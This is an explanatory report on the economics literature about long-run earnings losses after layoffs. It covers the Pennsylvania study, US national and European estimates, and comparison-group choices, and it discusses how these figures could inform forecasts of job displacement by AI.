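# What long-run earnings losses from layoffs can tell us about job displacement by advanced AI

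## What is job displacement, and what would a forecast take from it?

Job displacement is the loss of a job because the employer closed, moved, cut staff or abolished the position, rather than because of the worker's conduct or choice. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimates that between 1 and 7 percent of the workforce is displaced each year. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 3.3 million people who, between January 2023 and December 2025, lost jobs they had held for at least three years (*Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026*, 2026).

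Most displaced workers find work again, but many earn less for years than they would have if they had kept their jobs. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, in *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers*, found that for experienced workers in Pennsylvania, this shortfall was still about 25 percent of their earlier pay five years after the job ended. Forecasters now use results like this to estimate what people would lose if AI took over their work. For example, Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, tuned a model of AI adoption to answers from the official US survey of displaced workers. How useful such a forecast is depends partly on what the older studies measured and which workers they covered.

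### Who counts as displaced

The official US definition of displacement depends on why the job ended. Every second January, interviewers ask people aged 20 and over whether they lost or left a job in the past three calendar years because of a plant closing, too little work or a similar reason. Those who say yes then choose a specific reason. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts them as displaced only if their plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work, or their position or shift was abolished (*Worker Displacement*, 2024). It excludes people whose seasonal job ended or whose own business failed.

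The Bureau counts people who "lost or left" a job for one of the listed reasons, so someone who resigns because the plant is about to close is displaced, but someone who quits for a better offer isn't. The definition excludes dismissals for cause, meaning for poor work or bad behaviour, and temporary layoffs, after which the worker returns to the same employer. However, *Back to Work* (Quintini and Venn, 2013), which compared 14 countries for the OECD, also counted dismissals for cause where it relied on workers' own accounts.

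Researchers mostly study long-tenured workers, those with at least three years in the lost job (six in some studies). Of the 6.3 million Americans displaced from 2021 to 2023, only 2.6 million were long-tenured. Employers report far more layoffs than that. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, put them at about 9 million per quarter in 2011 and thought that many, perhaps most, job losses cost the worker little. The Pennsylvania workers had at least six years with their employer, a group that Jacobson and colleagues estimated at 18 percent of all US displacements. A forecaster who applied the loss measured on that 18 percent to all displaced workers would probably get a number that is much too high.

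### What one worker loses

Maria, an invented worker, is 45 and handles claims for an insurance company at $50,000 a year. All amounts are in constant dollars. Her employer lays her off. If she had stayed, her pay would have risen by $600 a year. In the first year, after some months without work, she earns $20,000 less than she would have in her old job. She then takes a job that pays $6,000 a year less than the old one would have paid by then, and she keeps it until she is 65.

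| Year after layoff | Would have earned | Earns | Drop from old pay | Gap from what she would have earned | Gap, discounted at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,600 | $30,600 | $19,400 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 5 | $53,000 | $47,000 | $3,000 | $6,000 | $4,936 |
| 10 | $56,000 | $50,000 | $0 | $6,000 | $3,868 |
| 20 | $62,000 | $56,000 | −$6,000 | $6,000 | $2,374 |
| All 20 years | $1,126,000 | $992,000 | $8,000 | $134,000 | $92,512 |

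By year 10 Maria is back at her old pay, but she still earns $6,000 a year less than she would have without the layoff. Comparing only her old and new pay would not show this loss. Over twenty years, her total shortfall is $8,000 when measured against her old pay, because later raises offset the early drop, and $134,000 when measured against what she would have earned. In the research and in the rest of this report, "earnings loss" means the gap between what a worker earns and what they would have earned without the layoff.

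The present-value loss adds up the yearly gaps and gives later years less weight, since a dollar in twenty years is worth less than a dollar now:

Present-value loss = gap₁ + gap₂/1.05 + gap₃/1.05² + … + gap₂₀/1.05¹⁹

For Maria this comes to about $92,500, or 1.85 years of her old pay. Davis and von Wachter used the same discount rate and the same twenty years, and found an average loss of 1.71 years of old pay for American men aged 50 or under who had at least three years in the job. The total depends on the discount rate and on how many years of losses are counted. At 3 percent, Maria's loss would be about $106,000. Jacobson and colleagues got about $50,000 in 1987 dollars when they stopped counting six years after the job ended, and about $80,000 when they assumed that the losses would last until age 65.

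Real data show the same difference between the drop and the gap. Among Pennsylvanians who left shrinking firms at the end of 1981, average pay in 1986 was $2,108 below its level in the late 1970s. Over the same years, the pay of workers who kept their jobs rose by $3,095, so the gap was $5,203, about two and a half times the drop. These stayers are the comparison group, whose earnings are used to estimate what the displaced workers would have earned. Farber, in *Job Loss in the United States, 1981-2001*, likewise found that forgone raises were an important part of the cost even for people back in full-time work. The last pay slip can also be a poor baseline, because struggling firms often cut overtime and hours before laying people off. The Pennsylvanians, for example, were already about $2,100 behind in the year they left.

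The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 62 percent of long-tenured Americans who lost a full-time job in 2021–2023 and had another by January 2024 earned at least as much as before. This figure needs care because it compares new pay only with old pay, and it leaves out everyone who was jobless, working part time or out of the labour force.

### Surveys and administrative records

Surveys record the worker's own reason for leaving a job, along with details such as occupation and schooling. But Quintini and Venn point out that someone who quickly found a better job may later describe a layoff as a decision to move on, so people who fared badly are overrepresented among those who report displacement. The official US survey tends to show smaller losses, even though this bias might be expected to make them larger. Davis and von Wachter attribute the smaller losses to the lack of a comparison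 group, the omission of earnings lost while out of work, and errors in what people report.

Administrative records, which governments keep for taxes and social insurance, show accurate earnings for very large numbers of people over decades, but not why a worker left a job. Researchers infer displacement from what happens to the employer. If a firm sheds 30 percent or more of its staff, they call the event a mass layoff and treat workers who leave around that time as displaced. Davis and von Wachter counted only firms with at least 50 employees whose staff fell by 30 to 99 percent within two years. To exclude temporary swings, they dropped firms that had just grown very fast or that soon hired back. They set the 99 percent ceiling to avoid counting firms that seem to vanish only because their records no longer link up.

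Records also don't show why a former employee has no recorded earnings. The person may be jobless, retired, self-employed or working in another state. Jacobson and colleagues left out the roughly 25 percent of leavers who never again had earnings in the Pennsylvania files. Including them would have raised the estimated loss by about 15 percentage points.

Flaaen, Shapiro and Sorkin, in *Reconsidering the Consequences of Worker Displacements*, checked the inference by linking the two sources, person by person. Only 55 percent of workers who left a firm during a mass layoff gave the firm's distress as their reason, but some who said they quit did so because they saw the layoff coming. So they compared how often workers quit, or left for other reasons, at stable and shrinking firms, and attributed the excess at shrinking firms to the contraction. By this method, the contraction caused about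 85 percent of the departures, and the estimated earnings losses were close to those from records alone.

The opposite error is larger. More than 70 percent of the departures that workers blamed on distress happened outside any mass layoff, so a researcher with only the records would miss them. Job losses from AI could be missed in the same way. If an insurer automates its claims department and lays off a tenth of its staff, it stays well under the 30 percent threshold, and Maria would not count as displaced in most studies of this type. The official survey would count her under "position or shift abolished". That reason accounted for 37.5 percent of long-tenured displacements in 2021–2023. Of the workers in that group, 58 percent were back at work in January 2024, compared with 70 percent of those whose plant or company had closed or moved.

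### From one worker to a forecast

The simplest forecast of what workers would lose is a sum:

Total loss = (number displaced × average loss per displaced worker) + losses of people who keep their jobs + losses of people never hired

If 100,000 people each lost what Maria loses, the part in brackets would come to about $9.25 billion. That sum covers only lost earnings, not unemployment benefits, damage to health, or whatever the economy gains from the technology.

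Layoff studies help estimate the average loss per displaced worker and very little else. They provide some evidence about people who keep their jobs. Jacobson and colleagues estimated that workers who stayed at distressed firms lost about 20 percent as much as those who left. People who are never hired don't appear in layoff data, because they had no job to lose. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) illustrates how much this omission might matter. In its simulated labour market, where firms begin with 250 positions and AI costs 70 percent of a human wage, AI leaves 12.2 fewer people employed. When firing costs are high enough to rule out dismissals, 5.0 fewer people are still employed than without AI, because AI fills openings that people would have filled. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, so their ratio shouldn't go into a forecast, but a forecaster who counts only layoffs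 could miss a large part of the loss.

The number of displaced workers has to come from another source, but published counts of exposed workers are not forecasts of layoffs. An exposed worker is someone whose occupation includes tasks that a technology can do, whether or not that person loses a job. A review of the research for Brookings, a Washington think tank, explains that exposure means AI might augment or replace an occupation's tasks. Exposure differs from actual use; several clerical occupations, for example, rank high on exposure but low on use. Measures of exposure also disagree with one another.

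Suppose Maria's company has 100 claims handlers and AI becomes able to do 40 percent of their work. All 100 are exposed. If cheaper claims handling brings in enough new business, the company may keep them all. If it wants only 60 and about 15 percent leave voluntarily each year, it can get there in a little over three years by not replacing them. Forty jobs are then gone but nobody is displaced, and the loss falls on people the company would otherwise have hired. If the company wants the savings within six months, it will have to lay off most of the 40. The same exposure can therefore lead to anywhere from zero to about 40 displaced workers. Workers with no exposure can also be displaced, such as the cleaner at an office that closes.

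Employment data don't yet show how much exposure to AI leads to lost work. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) re-examined comparisons of employment in more and less exposed occupations that had found no clear effect. The estimates were too imprecise to exclude even the extreme case in which every hour workers reported saving with AI became an hour of lost employment. Employers cited AI for 116,175 announced US job cuts through August 2026, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report August 2026* (2026), but executives have reasons to credit AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

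### When an old estimate carries over

Even for the average loss per displaced worker, past layoffs are a guide only if displacement by AI resembles them in five ways: who loses their jobs, why their pay falls, how many people lose their jobs at once, what other jobs exist, and how fast the displacement happens.

The workers in the classic studies differ from office and administrative workers, who rank high on AI exposure. In the Pennsylvania sample, 77 percent were men and 76 percent came from manufacturing. The sample would also have excluded a programmer one year into a first job.

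The reasons for the fall in pay may also differ. Jacobson and colleagues considered skills that suited one employer especially well, pay above the going rate (an employer pay premium, which a union might have won), and arrangements under which workers accept low pay early in return for higher pay later. In each case, the worker's higher pay depends on staying with one firm, so a layoff ends it. If AI makes a claims handler's skills less valuable at every insurer, Maria can't recover that loss by moving to another insurer. But a worwho never had an employer pay premium wouldn't lose pay from that source.

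The number of workers displaced matters because they compete for the same openings and training places. In the Pennsylvania estimates, a worker displaced in Pittsburgh in 1982, when the local economy was very weak, had an earnings loss in the fifth year equal to 34 percent of earlier pay. For a worker displaced in Philadelphia in 1985, the loss was 19 percent. Levy Yeyati models part of this effect through adjustment capacity, the number of displaced workers per year whom employers and training systems can move into new work. In that model, one more displacement at the peak costs the displaced worker 1.22 years of average earnings and costs other people in the queue another 1.29. If this is roughly right, the average loss rises with the number of workers displaced, so a forecast that multiplies that number by a fixed average will understate the total as displacement grows.

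Pennsylvania's displaced manufacturing workers who found new work in manufacturing had fifth-year losses of 17 to 19 percent, against 38 percent for those who left the sector. Some of that difference may reflect which workers managed to get back in. Workers from finance, insurance and real estate had the smallest fifth-year loss, only 3.5 percent, though the sample included just 183 of them. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that their skills may have transferred easily, or that similar firms were hiring because those industries were growing. Maria can't count on the same result, because if insurers automate claims work at the same time, the similar firms that hired her predecessors will be laying people off too.

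Faster automation can push more workers out of the labour force for good, even if it eventually displaces the same number. Levy Yeyati compares two paths to the same level of automation. Adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final level on the slow path, and 4.4 years on the fast one. The share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good is 8 percent on the slow path and 26 percent on the fast one. The 8 percent is an input taken from the January 2024 survey of displaced workers, while the 26 percent depends on an assumed adjustment capacity that nobody has measured. If that capacity were twice as large, fewer workers would leave on the fast path. If it were half as large, 24 percent would leave on the slow path.

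## How much do laid-off workers lose, and for how long?

*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) used records from Pennsylvania to estimate a lasting loss of about 25 percent of earlier pay. Most estimates of the average loss per displaced worker build on its method. Later US studies with broader samples mostly found smaller lasting losses of 9 to 20 percent, with the higher figures for people who lost their jobs in recessions. In Europe, the loss after five years ranges from about 11 percent in Sweden to 33 percent in Spain.

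### The Pennsylvania study

Employers in Pennsylvania report each worker's quarterly pay to the state for unemployment insurance. In the 1992 working-paper version of the study, Jacobson and colleagues used these records for a 5 percent sample of the workforce from 1974 to 1986, and added each employer's size, industry and location. They kept people born between 1930 and 1959 who had worked for the same firm since 1974 or earlier and had some pay in every calendar year. This gave them 9,568 people who had left their firms between 1980 and 1986, with a median age of 37, and 14,028 who had stayed.

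A departure counted as part of a mass layoff if the firm's employment in the following year was more than 30 percent below its peak in the late 1970s. This rule reduces the bias that could arise if employers lay off their weakest workers, whose pay would have lagged anyway. A firm that closes or sheds a third of its staff has less room to choose whom it lays off.

Workers in the mass layoffs began to earn less than expected about three years before they left. By their last quarter in the old job, the gap was about $1,000 a quarter (in 1987 dollars), and temporary layoffs had become more common. Their earnings then dropped sharply, by more than 50 percent of earlier pay according to Davis and von Wachter. Earnings partly recovered, but the gap hardly narrowed after the third year. Six years after leaving, these workers still earned $1,500 a quarter less than expected, a loss equal to 25 percent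 of their old pay. Since nobody in the sample went a whole calendar year without pay, the lasting gap came mainly from lower earnings among people who were working.

Using only the last year before separation as a baseline would have made the estimate nearly 50 percent smaller, because earnings had already dipped by then.

Workers who left firms that were not shrinking as much had about half the earnings loss, and their earnings recovered within three to five years. But this group includes people who quit for something better, so the loss for those who were laid off was probably larger. The group's average may therefore understate what workers would lose if a healthy company replaced one department with AI.

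### The regression behind the estimate

To turn pay records into an earnings loss, Jacobson and colleagues fitted an equation that most later studies have adapted:

Earningsᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + βXᵢₜ + Σₖ δₖDᵏᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here i stands for a worker and t for a quarter of a year (later studies mostly use whole years).

- αᵢ is the worker effect, a fixed amount for each person. It absorbs everything that permanently raises or lowers that person's pay, whether or not the records show it.
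- γₜ is the time effect, the amount by which pay in general was higher or lower in that quarter, for instance because of a recession.
- Xᵢₜ contains age and age squared, with separate effects for men and women, and β converts them into dollars.
- Dᵏᵢₜ is an indicator that equals 1 if, in quarter t, worker i left the firm k quarters ago, and 0 otherwise. A negative k means that the worker will leave in the future. For workers who stayed, every indicator is 0.
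- δₖ is the average effect on earnings k quarters after leaving. A negative δₖ is an earnings loss.
- εᵢₜ is whatever the other terms don't explain.

The sum runs from 20 quarters before the worker leaves to the last quarter in the data. Earlier quarters serve as the baseline because the layoff is assumed to have no effect on pay more than five years in advance.

Maria, the claims handler, earned $47,000 five years before her layoff and earns $47,000 again five years after it. Over those ten years, similar people who kept their jobs received raises worth $6,000. Her δ for year five is the change in her pay minus the change in theirs, or −$6,000. The regression averages such differences over thousands of workers. It groups workers by years since displacement, so someone displaced in 1981 and observed in 1984 counts together with someone displaced in 1982 and observed in 1985.

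The method assumes that without the layoff, the leavers' pay would have grown like the stayers' pay. To check this, the authors gave each worker a separate growth trend, in case firms tended to lay off people whose pay was already growing slowly. This made the estimated loss larger. They also looked at δ five years before the layoff, when it should be close to zero. It differed slightly from zero in the simple version, but the difference disappeared once they added the trends.

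### One layoff often leads to another

Much of the lasting loss comes from later layoffs. *Persistent Effects of Job Displacement* (Stevens 1997) uses data from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a US survey that interviews the same families repeatedly. In the working-paper version, *Long-Term Effects of Job Displacement*, earnings were 25 percent lower and wages 12 percent lower in the year after a job loss. Six or more years later, both were still about 9 percent lower. But among workers who were not displaced again, earnings were only 1 percent lower and wages 4 percent lower.

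Keeping the next job might not have erased the loss for workers who were laid off again, because those who avoid a second layoff may be more capable or may have found better employers. Stevens found that repeated job losses were not heavily concentrated in any identifiable group, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule out differences that the survey didn't record.

For a forecast, this creates a risk of double counting. Suppose AI displaces 100,000 people and 30,000 of them lose their next job within a few years. The standard long-run loss after a first layoff already includes losses from later ones, so the forecaster should multiply it by 100,000 people, not 130,000 layoffs. The size of that loss also depends on whether the comparison group can lose jobs later. *Choosing a Control Group for Displaced Workers* (Krolikowski, 2017) allowed this and cut the long-run estimate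 from 25 percent to as little as 5 percent.

### Beyond Pennsylvania

Western Pennsylvania had double-digit unemployment for part of the 1980s, so its workers may have lost more than people would elsewhere. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited*, Couch and Placzek (2010) ran a similar analysis on Connecticut's records. Workers there who were displaced in mass layoffs lost more than 30 percent of their earnings at first, and as much as 15 percent six years later. Couch and Placzek attribute the difference between the states to Pennsylvania's unusually high proportion of workers who drew unemployment benefits, the group that bore most of the losses in both states. This suggests that 25 percent is too high as a general figure for long-tenured workers, even if the comparison group is sound.

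Von Wachter, Song and Manchester (2011) extended the work to the whole country using Social Security earnings records. They compared long-tenured workers who left in mass layoffs with similar workers who stayed with their employer that year and the next two. According to Davis and von Wachter's summary of the results, people displaced in the early 1980s at first lost more than 30 percent of their earlier pay per year, and were still 15 to 20 percent behind after 20 years. For layoffs during the expansion of the late 1980s, the losses faded only after 15 years.

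The median worker lost about as much as the average, and for longer, so the average isn't the result of a few people with very large losses. The recovery was also slow in dollar terms. The Social Security Administration's *Long-Term Joblessness and Earnings* puts the annual loss after the 1980–1982 recession at about $13,900 in the seventh year and about $10,700 in the twentieth.

### Layoffs in good times and bad

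Davis and von Wachter used the same national records to study how losses depend on the state of the economy. They ran the regression separately for each year of displacement from 1980 to 2005 and added a term that lets the pay of high and low earners grow at different rates. Men displaced in expansions lost 25 percent of their earlier pay in the first year, and their annual loss was still about 10 percent ten to twenty years later. For men displaced in recessions, the loss was 39 percent in the first year and 15 to 20 percent in the long run. The two paths are roughly parallel, which suggests that the initial loss depends on the job market at the time of the layoff and that earnings then recover at a similar pace.

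The present value of lost earnings averaged 1.4 years of pre-layoff pay for men laid off when national unemployment was below 6 percent, and 2.8 years for those laid off when it was above 8 percent. These figures, like the overall average of 1.71 years, are for long-tenured men aged 50 or under and count 20 years of losses, discounted at 5 percent.

| National unemployment in the year of the layoff | Share of years, 1980–2005 | Present-value loss, in years of earlier pay | Present-value loss, as a share of what the men would have earned |
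|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 23% | 1.06 | 9.9% |
| 5.0–5.9% | 35% | 1.56 | 10.9% |
| 6.0–6.9% | 13% | 1.58 | 10.7% |
| 7.0–7.9% | 21% | 2.07 | 14.4% |
| 8% or more | 8% | 2.82 | 19.8% |

The highest estimate, a loss of 2.8 years of pay when unemployment exceeds 8 percent, is based on only about two of the 26 years studied, from the early 1980s. A forecaster who uses it because they expect AI to cause high unemployment is therefore relying on one recession that hit manufacturing hard. Across all the years, a rise in unemployment from 5 to 9 percent is associated with a rise in the loss from 1.6 to 2.5 years of pay. But unemployment accounts for only about 27 percent of the variation between years, so a forecast based on it alone could be far off.

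Some of the 20-year totals also rely a good deal on extrapolation. The records end in 2008, so only people displaced by 1988 have a full 20 years of later earnings. For every group, Davis and von Wachter assumed that losses after the tenth year would shrink at the average rate they had observed. For people displaced from 1999 onwards, they had to extrapolate some of the first ten years too.

The 1.71-year average gives each calendar year equal weight, although far more people lose their jobs in bad years. Among the men in this sample, the share displaced in a mass layoff rose from 1.9 percent in 1980 to 5.0 percent in 1983. Because losses are also larger in those years, the average loss per displaced man was higher than 1.71 years.

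Researchers disagree about how much people lose when the economy is strong. Couch, Placzek and Nicholas Jolly found negligible long-term losses for Connecticut workers displaced in good times, according to UConn Today, the University of Connecticut's news site. The national figure for expansions is about 10 percent. In Pennsylvania, Jacobson and colleagues estimated that if the job market throughout the state had been as strong as Philadelphia's, the average long-term loss would have been only 30 percent smaller. The national sample is much larger and covers several expansions, so it's probably the better guide, but a forecast for a strong economy should allow for losses well below 10 percent.

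These losses are also hard to reproduce with economists' usual models of unemployment, in which workers search for jobs and firms search for workers. In the basic versions Davis and von Wachter tested, losing a job cost workers roughly a tenth of the measured loss. A richer version, in which people restart in low-paid jobs and move up over time, still produced less than a quarter of the measured loss, and the loss barely differed between good years and bad. Estimates of the cost of AI displacement from such a model will be far too low unless the model is first calibrated to the measured losses.

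Unemployment benefits replace only part of the loss, and a modest share even in Germany, where they are generous and long-lasting. Earnings records also don't show the harm to workers' health. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) found that death rates among mature men who lost stable jobs in Pennsylvania rose by up to 100 percent in the first years after the layoff. If the smaller increase that followed lasted for life, it would shorten life expectancy by 1 to 1.5 years. Davis and von Wachter call this a very bad case because Pennsylvania's recession was so deep.

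### Why losses differ so much within Europe

National studies are a poor basis for comparing countries. Estimates of earnings losses in France alone range from 16 to 36 percent, because researchers define displacement differently and compare displaced workers with different groups. *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by applying one method to seven countries.

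They studied workers aged 50 or under with at least three years in the job, at workplaces with at least 50 employees that cut staff by 30 percent or more. They matched each displaced worker with one who was not displaced that year, was of the same sex and in the same industry, and had similar earnings, age, tenure and employer size. Then they compared the pairs' earnings from five years before the layoff to five years after, counting people without work as earning zero.

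| Country | Earnings loss, year 1 | Earnings loss, year 5 | Fall in the chance of having any work, year 5 | Loss in daily pay among those at work, year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 20% | 11% | 4 points | 8% |
| Denmark | 18% | 12% | 4 points | 4% |
| France | 20% | 12% | 6 points | 7% |
| Austria | 39% | 22% | 9 points | 12% |
| Portugal | 35% | 24% | 17 points | 5% |
| Italy | 40% | 28% | 18 points | 7% |
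| Spain | 46% | 33% | 16 points | 17% |

Losses are large in southern Europe mainly because many displaced workers there don't find another job. Among those working five years after a layoff, Austrians had taken a much larger cut in daily pay than the Portuguese, but displaced Portuguese workers lost slightly more overall because so many had no work. If the people without work would otherwise have earned the average, missing jobs account for about 17 of the 24 percentage points lost in Portugal and fewer than 4 of the 12 lost in Denmark.

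Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent withdrawal from work made up 75 to 80 percent of the employment effect in Italy, Spain and Portugal. Of the workers displaced there in 2010, between 15 and 25 percent had not worked again five years later. The top of that range is close to the 26 percent on Levy Yeyati's fast path. Some of these workers may return after five years, but the comparison suggests that very high rates of withdrawal don't require an unprecedented technology.

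Differences in workers' age, pay and other recorded characteristics explain little of the gap between countries. Denmark and Sweden have both generous welfare states and small losses, but seven countries are too few to show that the two are causally linked. Timing may also matter, since the Spanish data begin only in 2007 and so cover the financial crisis and the years of very high unemployment that followed. An estimate from one country can also go out of date within a couple of decades. Italy's loss grew from about 25 percent in the 1990s to 40 percent in the 2010s, apparently because displaced workers increasingly ended up in lower-paid temporary jobs.

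A forecaster also can't compare these figures directly with the American ones, because the Pennsylvania study compared laid-off workers with workers who stayed with one employer throughout. Bertheau and colleagues found that a similar rule could double the estimated loss in their own data.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

The recent estimates are for older kinds of job loss and use longer records or new methods. Nobody has ten years of earnings data for people displaced by generative AI. Someone who lost a job to it in 2023 has at most three years of earnings since then.

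The evidence closest to the AI case comes from a research note by Goldman Sachs economists Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels, reported by Fortune (2026). They followed more than 20,000 Americans in two cohorts, one born in the 1950s and 1960s and the other in the 1980s. Over the ten years after a job loss, the real earnings of workers displaced by technology grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who were never displaced, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. If that is right, a forecast that applies the average loss from all layoffs to technological ones could predict only about half the actual loss. But Mei and Rindels identified technological displacement by workers' occupations, so their group may include people who lost their jobs for other reasons.

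Other new work suggests the losses may be smaller. *Estimating Treatment Effects in Panel Data Without Parallel Trends* (2026) drops the assumption that, without the layoff, displaced workers' pay would have moved in parallel with the comparison group's. This lowers the estimated annual loss from €8,823 to €5,851 five years after the layoff, and from €7,554 to €4,221 after nine. The reduction fits with signs that the displaced workers' earnings were already falling before the layoff.

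In *Job Displacement and Earnings Losses*, Fallick, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2025) found that displaced workers who spent little or no time out of work lost no earnings on average. Large, lasting losses followed long periods without a job. Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues (2025) report that earlier studies generally found persistent losses of 15 to 25 percent. In their own German study, *Adjusters and Casualties* (2025), losses varied widely even among workers of the same age, sex and education displaced by the same firm. An average may therefore be good enough for estimating a national total but of little use for predicting what will happen to a particular worker.

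### The main estimates side by side

The percentages below are shares of earlier pay. Because the samples and comparison groups differ, small differences between rows mean little.

| Study | Place | Years of job loss | Sample | About one year after | About five years after | Ten or more years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobson and colleagues | Pennsylvania | 1980–1986 | At least six years in the job; firm shrank by more than 30% | More than 50% at first | 25% (year 6) | – |
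| Stevens | United States | 1970s–1980s | Survey respondents, employers of any size | 25% | 9% (six or more years) | – |
| Von Wachter, Song and Manchester | United States | Early 1980s | At least three years in the job; firms with 50 or more employees | More than 30% | – | 15–20% (year 20) |
| Couch and Placzek | Connecticut | Around 2000 | Workers affected by mass layoffs | More than 30% at first | Up to 15% (year 6) | – |
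| Davis and von Wachter, expansions | United States | 1980–2005 | Men aged 50 or under; at least three years in the job; firms with 50 or more employees | 25% | – | About 10% |
| Davis and von Wachter, recessions | United States | 1980–2005 | Same | 39% | – | 15–20% |
| Bertheau and colleagues | Denmark, Sweden, France | 1983–2017, varying by country | Aged 50 or under; at least three years in the job; workplaces with 50 or more employees | 18–20% | 11–12% | – |
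| Bertheau and colleagues | Austria | 1987–2018 | Same | 39% | 22% | – |
| Bertheau and colleagues | Italy, Portugal, Spain | 1992–2019, varying by country | Same | 35–46% | 24–33% | – |

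## How far do the estimates depend on who is compared with whom?

Jacobson and colleagues compared workers who lost their jobs with workers who stayed employed throughout 1980–1986, and found a long-run earnings loss of 25 percent. Krolikowski reviewed the 14 most-cited papers on displaced workers since 2001 and found that 8 used a similar main comparison group, people who never lost a job during the study. But nobody knows on the day of a layoff which of the remaining workers will keep their jobs for the next six or ten years. A researcher who selects those workers afterwards is choosing them partly for their good luck, which makes the displaced workers' losses look larger than they were.

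### A loss that isn't there

A simple example, adapted from Krolikowski, shows how this happens. Suppose everyone who works earns $50,000 a year and has a 15 percent chance each year of losing their job. People who lose a job earn nothing that year, then start a new one the next year at the same pay and with the same risk. A layoff therefore costs one year's pay and has no lasting effect.

Suppose 1,000 people lose a job for the first time in 2010. In 2015, about 150 of them are out of work again and the other 850 earn $50,000, so the average across all 1,000 is $42,500. People who never lost a job during the study all earn $50,000. A researcher who compares the two groups will find a loss of $7,500, or 15 percent, five years after the layoff, and the same loss in every later year.

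If the researcher instead compares the 1,000 with everyone who kept their job in 2010, whatever happened to them later, the estimated loss disappears. About 15 percent of the comparison group are also out of work in 2015, so both groups average $42,500.

The real risk is lower than 15 percent, but real layoffs reduce pay for more than a year, so the effects of later layoffs accumulate. In the US survey data that Krolikowski used, people who kept their jobs in a given year had a 3 to 4 percent chance of losing one in each later year. At 3.5 percent a year, about 30 percent of them would lose a job at least once within ten years, and the strict rule removes all of these people from the comparison group. In a 1993 book, Jacobson and colleagues noted that about 35 percent of the workers in their sample had been displaced and that their method would tend to give larger losses than the looser one,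 but they didn't measure the difference.

### From 25 percent to 5

Krolikowski measured it using data on 10,830 household heads interviewed for the Panel Study of Income Dynamics between 1968 and 2009. Both versions of the test used the same people and regression, and differed only in which job losses the indicators covered.

In the strict version, the indicators count the years since a person's first displacement, and the comparison group is people who have not lost a job. In the looser version, the indicators count the years before and after any displacement. For someone who lost jobs in 1980 and 1985, the indicators for "three years after a displacement" and "two years before a displacement" both equal 1 in 1983. People who lose a job in a given year are then compared with people who keep theirs that year, even if the latter lose a job in some other year.

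Both versions show an initial loss of around 30 percent. Ten years later, the loss is still about 25 percent in the strict version but under 5 percent in the looser one. In the looser version, the loss is statistically indistinguishable from zero from the eighth year on. However, the estimates are imprecise, and the difference between the two versions is not statistically significant in the last two years.

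The looser version probably understates the loss. In the first two years after a first displacement, the yearly chance of another is above 10 percent, compared with an average of 4.5 percent for the whole sample, and it takes about ten years to return to normal. If the first layoff causes this extra risk, the resulting losses from later layoffs should count as part of the loss from the first, but the looser version counts them separately. Krolikowski corrected for this with a simulation and found a loss of about 9 percent after ten years if the first layoff causes all of the extra risk. The average loss in this sample is therefore probably between 5 and 9 percent.

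Looking only at displaced workers who fared well afterwards causes the opposite error, making losses look too small. Stevens found almost no long-run loss among workers who were never displaced again. When Krolikowski counted years from each person's most recent job loss, displaced workers appeared to earn about 20 percent more after ten years than they would have without the layoff, which is hard to believe.

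### Large losses under the looser rule

Several studies with looser comparison groups still find large losses, which weakens the objection. Davis and von Wachter required their comparison workers to stay with the employer only in the year of the layoff and the next two. These workers could lose their jobs after that, yet the estimated long-run losses were still 10 to 20 percent.

When Krolikowski applied Davis and von Wachter's method to the survey data, the losses were about as small as with the looser version. The difference between under 5 percent and 10 to 20 percent must therefore come mostly from the data and the people in them. Davis and von Wachter studied long-tenured men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs. Krolikowski set no minimum time in the job and included layoffs of every size, along with some people dismissed for cause, because the survey has a single category for "laid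 off" and "fired".

*Reconsidering the Cost of Job Loss* (Cederlöf, 2025) applied both rules to Swedish mass layoffs from 2005 to 2015. When comparison workers could later lose their jobs, the estimated earnings loss was about 27 percent after two years and 14 percent after ten. Requiring them to stay employed throughout raised the long-run estimate to 21 percent. The strict rule thus accounts for a third of the larger Swedish estimate, compared with four-fifths of the larger estimate in the US survey. *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss* (2024) matched Swedish workers whose workplace closed with workers whose workplace did not close that year, and Cederlöf describes its results as very similar. The seven-country study by Bertheau and colleagues also used a looser rule and still found large losses.

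The two rules measure different losses. Jacobson and colleagues defined the loss as the difference between losing the job and being able to keep it "indefinitely". The looser rule measures the difference between losing the job this year and not losing it this year but still facing the usual risks afterwards. For Maria, the claims handler, the second measure is the relevant one unless her job was otherwise safe until retirement. Even without AI, her insurer might have merged with another or moved her office.

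### People with no recorded earnings

Many researchers drop anyone who goes a full calendar year without recorded pay. This removes people who chose to retire, but also the people the layoff hurt most.

Flaaen and colleagues could tell the two groups apart with their linked survey. More than 40 percent of the job leavers in their sample went on to have at least one calendar year without recorded pay. Most had left for reasons such as retirement, family or illness. Among those who blamed the firm's distress, 40 percent said they were looking for work in that year, compared with 6 percent of the rest.

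The long-run loss was about 15 percentage points larger when everyone without pay was counted as earning zero than when they were all dropped. Counting only those who were looking for work gave a loss about halfway between the two, roughly double the loss when everyone without pay was dropped. This middle figure is probably the best measure of what layoffs cost people who still want to work. It may be slightly too high, because the records leave out federal employees and miss some informal work, so some people counted as earning zero did have jobs. But people who reported such unrecorded earnings after a distress layoff made only about $4,500 a quarter on average, so counting them as zero doesn't exaggerate the loss by much.

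The Pennsylvania figure of 25 percent therefore contains two errors that partly offset each other. The choice of comparison group makes the estimated loss too large, and excluding people who had a year of no pay makes it too small. A forecaster who corrects only the first error will underestimate the loss.

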